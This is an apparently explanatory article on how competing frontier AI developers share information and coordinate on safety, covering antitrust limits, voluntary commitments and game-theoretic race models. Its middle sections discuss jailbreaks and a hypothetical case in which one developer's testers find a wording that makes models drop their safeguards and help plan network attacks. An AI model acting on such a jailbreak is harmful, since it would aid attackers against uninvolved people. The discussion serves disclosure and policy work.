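# Coordination and Information Sharing Among AI Developers

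## What AI developers could share and what they could agree on

The companies that build the most capable AI systems can warn one another of dangers, or agree on a common response to them, while still competing. These steps can be as small as one company's security team writing to another's, or as drastic as several companies stopping the same kind of work at the same time.

AI developers have reason to share information and make agreements because evidence about AI risks is limited. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on guidance from over 100 independent experts. The existing evidence is also scattered across companies, each of which has its own test results, misuse records and accidents, and sees little of the others'. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on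 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include frontier developers, argues that the leading AI powers and companies have an interest in agreeing to share information.

### The companies and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Most of these are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Three companies have dominated the field: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Pejic (2026) writes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that Meta and SpaceX have their own models but little influence in the market, and that Microsoft and Amazon work largely with other companies' models. Pejic thinks OpenAI is falling behind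 Anthropic and Google, though ChatGPT still leads among consumers.

AI developers compete for customers and for the money to buy computing power. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and the company had nearly $900 billion in spending commitments (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion. The ranking can change quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes Anthropic overtaking OpenAI, which had been the larger of the two. A company with bills of that size has little room for a late product or a damaging headline, and this affects much of what is described below.

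### Why one company's weakness is often another's

Models from competing developers often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the models matched 60% of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, matched on more than 99% of the questions that both missed. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, regardless of who made them. If that pattern holds, frontier models should have the most similar errors.

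*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports something similar for forecasts. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests this is because the companies train on much the same public internet, adjust their models with similar methods based on human feedback, and build on the same basic architecture. These causes are plausible, but the paper did not test them separately. The correlation matters for anyone who uses one company's model to check another's, because this safeguard assumes that the two fail under different conditions, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out.

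Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a technique for getting past them. The British government's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The systems did not necessarily share the same weakness, though. The institute also found that the strength of safeguards varied hugely between developers, and that jailbreaking one leading system took about 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months before. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, stresses that some flaws do affect many developers' systems at once. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model therefore has good reason to suspect that it works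 on rivals' models, but can't be certain until somebody tries it on them.

### Telling and agreeing

Cooperation among AI developers can mean exchanging information or coordinating conduct. When companies exchange information, each remains free to decide what to do with it. Coordination binds their decisions with a promise or brings them into line through an understanding. If a company could receive a message and do nothing without breaking its word, the companies are exchanging information rather than coordinating.

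The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit body through which six developers tell one another about threats. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* defines information sharing as the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, usually before any harm occurs. It distinguishes this from incident reporting, which is formally notifying an authority after a harmful or dangerous event, and from incident response, which is containing an incident and recovering from it.

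An agreement can sometimes make an unwilling company act, which a warning cannot do. The difference between telling and agreeing also matters legally, because competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) forbids agreements and conduct that suppress competition between companies. It is meant to protect customers, who tend to get lower prices, better quality and more choice when rivals make their decisions separately.

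Sharing information can become coordination even without a signed agreement. In an American lawsuit that Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) summarises, the plaintiffs allege that turkey producers exchanged confidential price data through a shared service and used it to cut supply and raise prices. Lawyers call such data competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts, such as prices, release dates or research plans, that would help rivals align their conduct. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, an analysis of US law, Felstead (2025) warns that AI developers could do something similar if a safety discussion strayed into launch dates. Felstead thinks most safety cooperation is probably legal, but uncertainty may still deter companies. The FTC, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, has asked the public what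 further guidance competitors need when they collaborate, including on sharing information and data.

A company can also limit itself without consulting anybody. If it halts a project purely by its own decision, there is no agreement that could violate competition law, but its rivals may carry on. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 seems to illustrate this problem. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it to mean that the company will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

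### From publishing to agreed limits

Publishing requires the least commitment from a company. The company makes a finding public and asks nothing of its readers, but it cannot control who reads the finding, so attackers can read it too.

A private warning goes to chosen recipients and usually comes with conditions. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for listed purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models or repairing their own systems. These conditions cover only how members use the information, so members can still build and sell what they like.

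Cross-testing, in which one developer runs safety tests on another's model, requires more trust because the tester sees a rival's weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic tried it in 2025 on models that were already publicly available. Felstead considers that restriction a possible shortcoming, since deeper access would allow earlier warning, but notes that a competitor might also learn about the market from an unreleased model. Felstead also lists two collaborations that are about as demanding: developers could pool computing power for safety work or jointly build models used only for safety tests. Both require contracts and budgets, but neither controls what a partner sells.

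Coordination begins in earnest when developers adopt common standards. Developers that use the same tests, or the same threshold for calling a model too dangerous to release, give up some of their freedom to decide these matters alone, even if they may later withdraw. Agreed limits on development restrict developers the most. The usual proposal is a coordinated pause, in which several developers agree to stop or slow specified work under stated conditions, such as when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A company may then have to delay its next product because a rival's model failed a test. A pause also requires verification, a way for each developer to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

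These options are ordered by how much commitment they require, not by how useful they are. A private warning that arrives in time may prevent more harm than a loosely worded standard.

### What there is to share

The members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", but other kinds of information are also worth sharing.

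| Kind of information | Who gains | What the sharer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities: ways past a model's safeguards or into the systems that hold it | Developers whose models have the same weakness, and the people an attacker would harm | A leak gives attackers a working method; rivals learn that the sharer's defences failed |
| Threats: who is attacking, and by what means | The developers an attacker will try next | Attackers may discover how the sharer detects them; the details may touch customers' private data |
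| Dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons or breaking into computers | Developers about to reach the same level, and governments | Rivals learn how strong an unreleased model is; regulators may step in |
| Test methods and results | Developers with weaker testing, and anyone comparing models | Others can train a model to pass a test they have seen; poor results put off customers |
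| Incidents and near-misses | Everyone who might repeat the mistake | Bad publicity, lawsuits and penalties |
| Safety techniques | Rivals, who save the cost of the research, and their users | The loss of a selling point, since a more reliable model is also a better product |
| Development plans: what a company will train or release, and when | Rivals, and anyone trying to arrange a joint slowdown | Lost commercial secrets, and trouble under competition law |

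The boundaries between these kinds are loose, and people in the field use the words differently. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term, covering any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. They use "incident" for a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A jailbreak that a tester has found but nobody has used to cause harm is thus a vulnerability. Once a criminal uses it to do damage, there is also an incident, and the developer's lawyers become more concerned about who is told.

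Most rows of the table have the same problem. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) observed that the company that shares an incident bears the downsides, while the benefits spread to everyone else. It added that AI developers, left to themselves, have reason to report mainly good news.

Development plans are a harder case, because sharing them may hurt customers. A company that knows its rival will release nothing before summer is under less pressure to compete. Yet agreeing to delay a project, the most ambitious form of coordination, could hardly be done without disclosing something about those plans, which competition law gives developers the most reason to withhold.

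### One jailbreak, three developers

Suppose testers at developer A find a way of wording requests that makes A's model drop its safeguards and help plan attacks on computer networks. Nothing in the method seems specific to A's model, so it probably also works on the models of developers B and C.

A can spend some engineering time repairing its own model and tell no one. B and C then stay exposed until they find the method themselves. If an attacker finds it first, the victims may be people who have never dealt with any of the three companies.

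A can warn B and C privately, but it must decide how much to tell them. The exact wording of the attack would let them reproduce the fault at once, but others could use it if it leaked. A general description is safer to send but easier to misunderstand. Either way, B and C learn that A's safeguards failed, and B might use that to win customers from A. If an outside researcher had found the method, B and C might not be warned at all. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so the researcher would have to notify A, B and C separately. The 12 reporting systems they surveyed each had between 4 and 20 compulsory fields.

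A might use an intermediary to stay anonymous. Brundage and colleagues proposed a neutral third party that would collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the sender's identity. This offers little anonymity among three developers, because B knows that it did not send the report and can infer that either A or C did.

Developer A can publish what it knows about the danger. This informs developer D, whom nobody thought to warn, but it also informs attackers. People who find faults in ordinary software commonly give its maker a fixed period to respond before they go public, but in 2020 Brundage and colleagues saw no comparable norm in AI. A deadline is also less useful when the fault can't be fully fixed. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse one wording of a request and find that a close variant still works.

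Suppose A chooses the private warning. B confirms the fault and repairs it within a week. C also confirms it but decides against the repair, which would make its model refuse too many harmless requests. C had not promised to repair the fault. A could now propose that none of the three release a new model until it withstands the method. If C accepted, it would be committed to fixing the fault before its next release. But the agreement would also delay A's own next product, and A would have to rely on C's honesty unless someone could verify C's tests. All three could be taken to court, because they would be competitors agreeing to keep products off the market.

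## How cooperation between developers became a research and policy question

Researchers first discussed relations between rival AI developers in papers about whether to publish AI research and how outsiders could check a company's claims. Studies devoted to the subject came several years later, after companies had begun making public promises about what they would tell each other.

### An aside about openness

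In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2016) asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers gave away their code and discoveries. He knew of no earlier academic work directly on this question. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest research at conferences, and the newly announced OpenAI had made openness part of its brand.

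Bostrom worried mainly about the final stage of a race between AI developers. Suppose that a method for controlling a very powerful AI system takes six more months to build and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a long lead can wait, but one whose rivals are close behind may lose its lead to a less careful developer if it waits. Bostrom (2017) argued that openness about code and science would make close races more likely. With more competitors near the front, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

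A footnote gives a simple model of why secrecy favours large groups. In the model, building the system takes several key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding each one in a given period. Ten researchers working together have a chance of about 9.6%. If the system needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the group is about 870 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is less than ten times as likely to find the third. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it illustrates how publishing can bring small groups into contention, which increases the number of parties any agreement would have to include.

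To Bostrom, openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. He saw openness about capabilities as a mixed case, since it would help society prepare but might also intensify the race.

Bostrom listed measures that would give developers a stake in one another's success, such as running joint research ventures, holding one another's stock and pledging to collaborate. This subject can be traced to a footnote about the pledges, where he suggested that a "trusted neutral third party" could monitor progress at different organisations, help them coordinate at key points and perhaps settle their disagreements. He did not discuss who would run such a body, or why a company in the lead would give it access.

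### A promise and a research agenda

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

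OpenAI's Charter promised to help a rival win in some circumstances, which few companies have promised in public. The promise was one-sided and left almost everything to OpenAI's judgement, including whether the rival shared its values and how likely the rival was to succeed. Bostrom had warned that a policy of openness cannot be a credible commitment if the company can reverse it later, and the same applies to this promise. Helping a rival would also have required an agreement between competitors, and the Charter does not mention competition law.

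OpenAI was then publishing most of its AI research, but it predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Bostrom had made much the same distinction between the two kinds of research.

In the same year, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out a research agenda for a field that barely existed. Dafoe asked readers to imagine a leading developer that expects a big push to give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months, and to consider what arrangements would then be needed to avoid "firms and countries dangerously racing". The agenda's discussion of races is mostly about states, though, and is in a chapter on international security. A footnote mentions self-regulation by companies and suggests studying why past efforts succeeded or failed.

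Dafoe's conjectures about when states will cooperate are also useful for thinking about companies. Cooperation is more likely when the parties trust each other and see great danger in failing to agree. It also helps if they know what counts as compliance, can check it quickly, and stand to lose little when someone cheats. Dafoe thought AI did worse than other fields on these practical points, though fear of a shared catastrophe might make up for some of that. By these criteria, a private warning about a jailbreak is easy to arrange, because a developer loses little if the recipient never returns the favour. A pause is much harder, because a company that secretly carries on could take its rivals' customers.

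Askell and colleagues' 2019 paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* described the pressure on companies to neglect safety as a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each has reason not to. Felstead still relied on that description in 2025.

### From principles to procedures

In April 2020 Brundage and colleagues proposed practical ways for developers to exchange information. Their report, which had contributors from OpenAI, Google and many universities, was mainly about how to make claims about AI checkable. One of its opening questions was how a developer could verify that its competitors were following best practices and not cutting corners to get ahead.

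The report suggested that developers exchange lessons learned and show one another that they were complying with shared norms. Companies could do this in pairs or through larger forums such as the Partnership on AI, and each could appoint people to keep in touch with the others. The report also pointed to membership organisations with stricter rules. In European telecommunications, for example, companies that hold patents essential to a common standard must license them on fair terms, and can be sued for breach of contract if they refuse.

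Another proposal was a community of red teamers from different organisations, who would search for a system's flaws as an attacker would. Few developers had all the expertise for this. A shared group would spread the cost, give smaller companies access to better testers and notice attacks that worked against several systems. Brundage and colleagues also warned that if everyone tested in the same way, they might all miss the same flaw and feel safer than they were.

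The report covered incident sharing in the most detail. It defined an incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. This is wider than the definition Longpre and colleagues later used, because it includes near-misses. Besides the neutral collector of reports described earlier, the scheme needed a secure database, publicity to encourage people to use it, and researchers to look for patterns. The Partnership on AI had already started a database, but volunteers and contractors filled the pilot with publicly known cases, so developers could not use it to learn about incidents their rivals had kept private.

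Under the proposal, each company would announce its procedures for sharing incidents, so that sharing would become routine. Experience with this voluntary scheme was also expected to inform any later government rules on reporting.

A footnote advised competitors to set out beforehand exactly what they could and could not share, because exchanging competitively sensitive information could raise antitrust concerns. A one-page appendix added that US courts had consistently rejected safety as a defence of anticompetitive behaviour.

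At first, few people wrote about the conflict between cooperation and competition law. *AI & Antitrust*, an article on European law by Hua and Belfield, called it "underexplored in the literature". The Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss AI risk, has a topic page called *Antitrust law*. In 2026 the page listed only seven posts, and the first was about a Dutch regulator banning an agreement among chicken producers to improve animal welfare.

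### Promises to governments

Information sharing became official policy in July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, a 2023 notice from the American privacy group EPIC). The second commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" (Digital Watch, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*). It covered trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The think tank CNAS (2023) described the promise as also extending to civil society and academia and including best practices for safety.

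Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which was founded the same month, later agreed to share information on many of the same subjects. But the promise was to "work toward" sharing, which a company could do for years without sharing anything. The companies also made the promise to a government, not to one another, so a developer whose rivals shared nothing with it had no obvious way to complain.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several regions made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. They also committed again to work toward information sharing. The central promise, to stop if the risks could not be kept below the threshold, had no direct equivalent in the White House text. But each company would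 set its own threshold, so they could stop at different points, and the commitments fell short of a coordinated pause.

The best evidence on whether companies kept such promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which used public information to score companies' actions against a rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which was not among the seven companies that first made the commitments, scored lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

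The figures cannot show whether the Forum caused this result. Its members are large, prominent companies that may simply have documented more of what they do. The totals also combine all the commitments, so a company could score well while telling its rivals very little. Private warnings are especially hard to score from outside, because a company that sends them properly may leave no public trace.

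The study's main criticism was of the commitments' design. Nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the companies' actions or inform the public of them, and the wording was often too vague to show what would count as keeping a promise. More than two years after the first commitments, much of what companies had done to fulfil them was still uncertain.

### The companies take up the question

By 2025 whole papers were devoted to cooperation between developers. Felstead focused on direct dealings between companies, arguing that they allow binding commitments and deeper collaboration than working through an intermediary such as the Forum. Felstead also argued that governments were at some distance from the frontier developers, so an important means of improving safety might lie inside the companies. The antitrust question that Brundage and colleagues had put in a footnote and an appendix now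 took up most of an article, which also proposed new legislation. Companies had been raising the question too, and Felstead quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic urged regulators to issue guidance on the safety coordination that antitrust law permits.

In *Our principles*, a new company statement published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" (Altman, 2026). He expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that serious safety problems were sufficiently solved "before proceeding further with our work".

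Altman's text does not repeat the promise to stop competing and assist a rival, though OpenAI kept the Charter on its website. Under the Charter, OpenAI might have to give up its own attempt so that another project could succeed, whereas under the 2026 principles it pauses to solve a problem with others and then continues. The newer version seems easier for a large company to honour, and it allows for several developers to keep competing. Unlike the Charter, which gave an example of a trigger, the newer version specifies none.

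By July 2026 the heads of three leading developers had published proposals for outside oversight, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become compulsory. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries. Calls for an agreed slowdown also grew during the year.

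The three men were competing as hard as anyone, and each had concluded that the companies should not be left to judge their own models. These plans are closer to Bostrom's neutral third party, except that the third party in them might have the power to say no. None of them relies on a private pact between developers.

### Is this a separate subject?

The first argument for treating cooperation between developers separately is that ordinary regulation of individual companies leaves it out. A regulator can require a developer to test its model and can judge the result by looking at that company alone. But a developer that finds a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models can obey every rule about its own product without warning them.

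Treaties between states are a closer comparison, and Dafoe's conditions for cooperation carry over fairly well, but companies are in a different legal position. Brundage and colleagues note that no outside authority can force a state to honour an arms control agreement, so states rely largely on the threat that others will break it too. Companies can sue a partner that breaks a contract. However, competition law, which does not apply to treaties between states, may forbid companies from agreeing to hold back a product.

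A critic can reply that developers need to cooperate only because governments have been slow to act. If the law made every frontier developer run the same tests and stop at the same point, a careful company would lose nothing to a careless one, and companies would not need to trust each other or make pacts. The European Union's AI Act offers some support for this argument. Felstead acknowledges that it raises safety practices in a coordinated way by requiring providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them. On this view, voluntary cooperation is a stopgap and might even give governments an excuse to wait.

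The critic is probably right about agreed limits on development, because a law could impose them more reliably than a pact could. The argument is weaker for warnings about attacks. While a company reports an attack to an authority as the law requires, the attacker can move on to the next developer, so someone still has to warn other developers quickly. Regulation and information sharing can evidently coexist, since Brundage and colleagues name nuclear power, a heavily regulated industry, alongside cybersecurity as a field where incident sharing is more mature than in AI.

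National laws also apply only within a country's borders, so a developer under strict rules may still want to reach an understanding with one in a country that has none. And the companies would have a large part in shaping the rules, since they know the most about the models. Axios reports that critics fear certification would entrench the biggest developers, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle it. If that happened, governments would have replaced a voluntary arrangement among a few companies with a compulsory one that favored those same companies.

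## Why competing developers may fail to cooperate, and what information changes

When a company sells a dangerous product, customers usually leave, victims sue and regulators impose fines. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accepted that AI companies face these pressures too, but argued that the pressures were weaker than in other industries and that competition could weaken them further. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

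### Why customers, courts and regulators may not be enough

Customers can avoid an unsafe product only if they can recognise it, and few can judge the safety of an AI model any better than that of aircraft software. Askell and colleagues added that developers may be overconfident about their own models, because the decisions of neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI, are hard to explain. It is a bad plan for buyers to wait and see which products cause accidents if a single accident could be irreversible.

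Many of the victims would not be customers. When a court buys a biased tool for assessing defendants, for example, the bias harms the defendants. Liability law can make companies pay for harm to outsiders, but it is hard to apply when the harm is spread across many people and no single company clearly caused it. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a worse one would cost it nothing more.

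Regulation could fill some of these gaps. But regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, they may act too slowly, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet they do not generally compete by dropping safety tests. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and customers already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, AI companies' incentives could improve as these pressures on them grow.

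When AI companies compete, one that cuts its testing to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, which gives them a reason to cut testing too. Once all of them have done so, they are in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem because every company would have preferred that nobody cut testing.

Some collective action problems are good for the public. In a price war, companies lose money but customers pay less, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one. A race to neglect safety is different because outsiders bear much of the harm. Askell and colleagues used "cooperate" narrowly, to mean maintaining an acceptable investment in safety, so companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete over everything else.

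### Two developers and a choice about testing

An example with invented numbers shows when cooperation is possible. Developers A and B compete for a market worth 100. Each can test its new model fully or cut testing to release sooner. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning the market. If only one cuts testing, that developer has an 80% chance.

Cutting testing also creates a risk of an accident that reduces each company's payoff by 100, through lost trust and restrictions on the whole industry. The risk is zero if both test fully, 20% if one cuts testing, and 30% if both do. The second company's cut adds less risk because the two models may share weaknesses. Each cell of the table gives A's expected payoff, then B's.

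| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A cuts testing | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

For example, if A alone cuts testing, it gets 80% of the market's value minus 20% of the cost of an accident, or 80 − 20 = 60.

If A expects B to test fully, A gets 60 by cutting testing and 50 by testing fully. If A expects B to cut testing, A gets 20 by cutting testing too and nothing by testing fully. A does better by cutting testing in both cases, and so does B, so they get 20 each when they could have had 50 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* made this comparison in 2026, when employees of AI companies said that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

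**Trust.** Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B testing fully. A's expected payoff is 50*p* if A tests fully and 60*p* + 20(1 − *p*) if it does not. The second payoff is higher for every value of *p*, so A would cut testing even if it trusted B completely.

**The cost of an accident.** Raise this cost from 100 to 200 for each company and leave everything else alone:

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
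|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 50, 50 | −20, 40 |
| A cuts testing | 40, −20 | −10, −10 |

If B tests fully, A now prefers to test fully too, because 50 is more than 40. But if B cuts testing, A still loses less by cutting too. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. A's best choice now depends on how much it trusts B, and it should test fully if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. In general, mutual testing becomes stable when an accident costs each company more than 150. If an accident costs each more than 300, each should test fully whatever the other does.

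**Market size.** If the cost of an accident returns to 100 and the market shrinks to 60, mutual testing is worth 30 to each company and cutting testing alone is worth 28, so cooperation is stable again. It is fragile, though, because A must be more than 80% confident that B will test. A larger market makes cooperation less stable. If the market and the cost of an accident both double to 200, every number in the first table doubles and the dilemma returns. Companies may therefore fear accidents more without becoming more careful, if the market grows in proportion to the cost of an accident.

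Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate: more trust in each other, a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss if a rival does not return their care, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a larger loss when everyone is careless. All five appear in these tables.

They proposed four strategies to improve these factors:

- Correct mistaken beliefs, for example that the risks are negligible or that the companies' interests conflict more than they do.
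- Work together on shared research problems, within the limits of competition law.
- Open more of AI development to outside oversight, in small steps, so that no company has much to lose if others fail to follow.
- Reward high safety standards and penalise low ones, through public criticism, money, law or early access to new computing hardware.

In the first table, better information about a rival's intentions would not change what either company does, so the companies need the rewards and penalties in order to cooperate. In the second table, a credible promise to cooperate could be enough.

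### Dealing with the same rival again

Developers release new models repeatedly, so a company that cuts testing now may face retaliation later. Suppose A and B face the first table again with each generation of models. Each tests fully until it discovers that the other has not, then cuts testing in every later round. A company that cheats gains an extra 10 in the first round but loses 30 in every later one. Mutual testing is then stable if, after each round, the chance of another is at least 25%.

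Slow discovery makes cooperation harder to sustain. If a company can cheat for two rounds before its rival finds out, the chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation rises to 50%. Cooperation also breaks down if both companies know which round is the last, since neither can retaliate afterwards. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a single round. They also warned that companies may disagree about what counts as cheating, and permanent punishment is a harsh response to a misunderstanding. Some forgiveness can prevent one error from permanently destroying trust.

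The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* using two companies that can change how fast they develop technology at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. While the leading company's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves.

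If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races. In between, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, as in the second table. In one example from this range, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race.

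Fudenberg and Koh then assumed that companies hide new models until they deploy them. A longer delay before deployment lets a company that cheats build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In part of the middle range, mutual restraint therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. This matters for frontier developers because their strongest models are often not public.

### When knowing more increases the danger

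In these examples, companies cooperate more easily if they can see whether their rivals are being careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates Bostrom's article on openness, instead examines information about how good each team is at building AI.

In the model, each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 that chooses full safety scores 0.2. A weaker team with a capability of 0.9 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.4 but a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

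A team that succeeds gets 1, and each of the other teams gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than taking risks.

With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capability, including its own.** Both choose the same safety level and have an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *x* raises a team's chance of winning by *x*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds *x*/2 to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. These effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1.
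- **Each team knows only its own capability.** It chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to 1. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. The follower would have to abandon safety altogether to catch up, which would make disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain by trying.

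The paper's formulas, which also cover larger numbers of teams, give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and *μ* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

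In the first row, each increase in knowledge makes a disaster more likely. When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team usually wins only if its rival is weak too. When everything is public, even two strong teams take large risks if their capabilities are close, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

The last row shows an exception. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues pointed this out, and also noted that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust. They recommended reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries or mergers.

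The ignorance in the first column was more plausible in 2013, when nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. Frontier developers now know a lot about their own abilities, so the useful comparison is between the second and third columns. The difference between those two is smaller, and its direction depends on the circumstances.

### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but dropped the assumption that the best score always wins. They had in mind two states competing for a dangerous military technology, where research succeeds or fails partly by luck. They called how much a small lead matters "decisiveness". In an otherwise even race, a state that gives up a tenth of full safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 52% if decisiveness is 1, and to about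 65% if it is 6. If decisiveness is infinite, the best score always wins, as in the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues agreed that states are at least as safe when they do not know even their own capabilities. But the researchers found that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when races were highly decisive. In one simulation, public knowledge became more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6.

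The results differ because public knowledge has two effects. States that discover a wide gap have less reason to compete, while states that discover they are close may cut safety to get ahead. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gives a state little advantage even in a close race, so the first effect is stronger. When even a tiny lead decides the race, close rivals have a strong reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues had studied only this extreme case.

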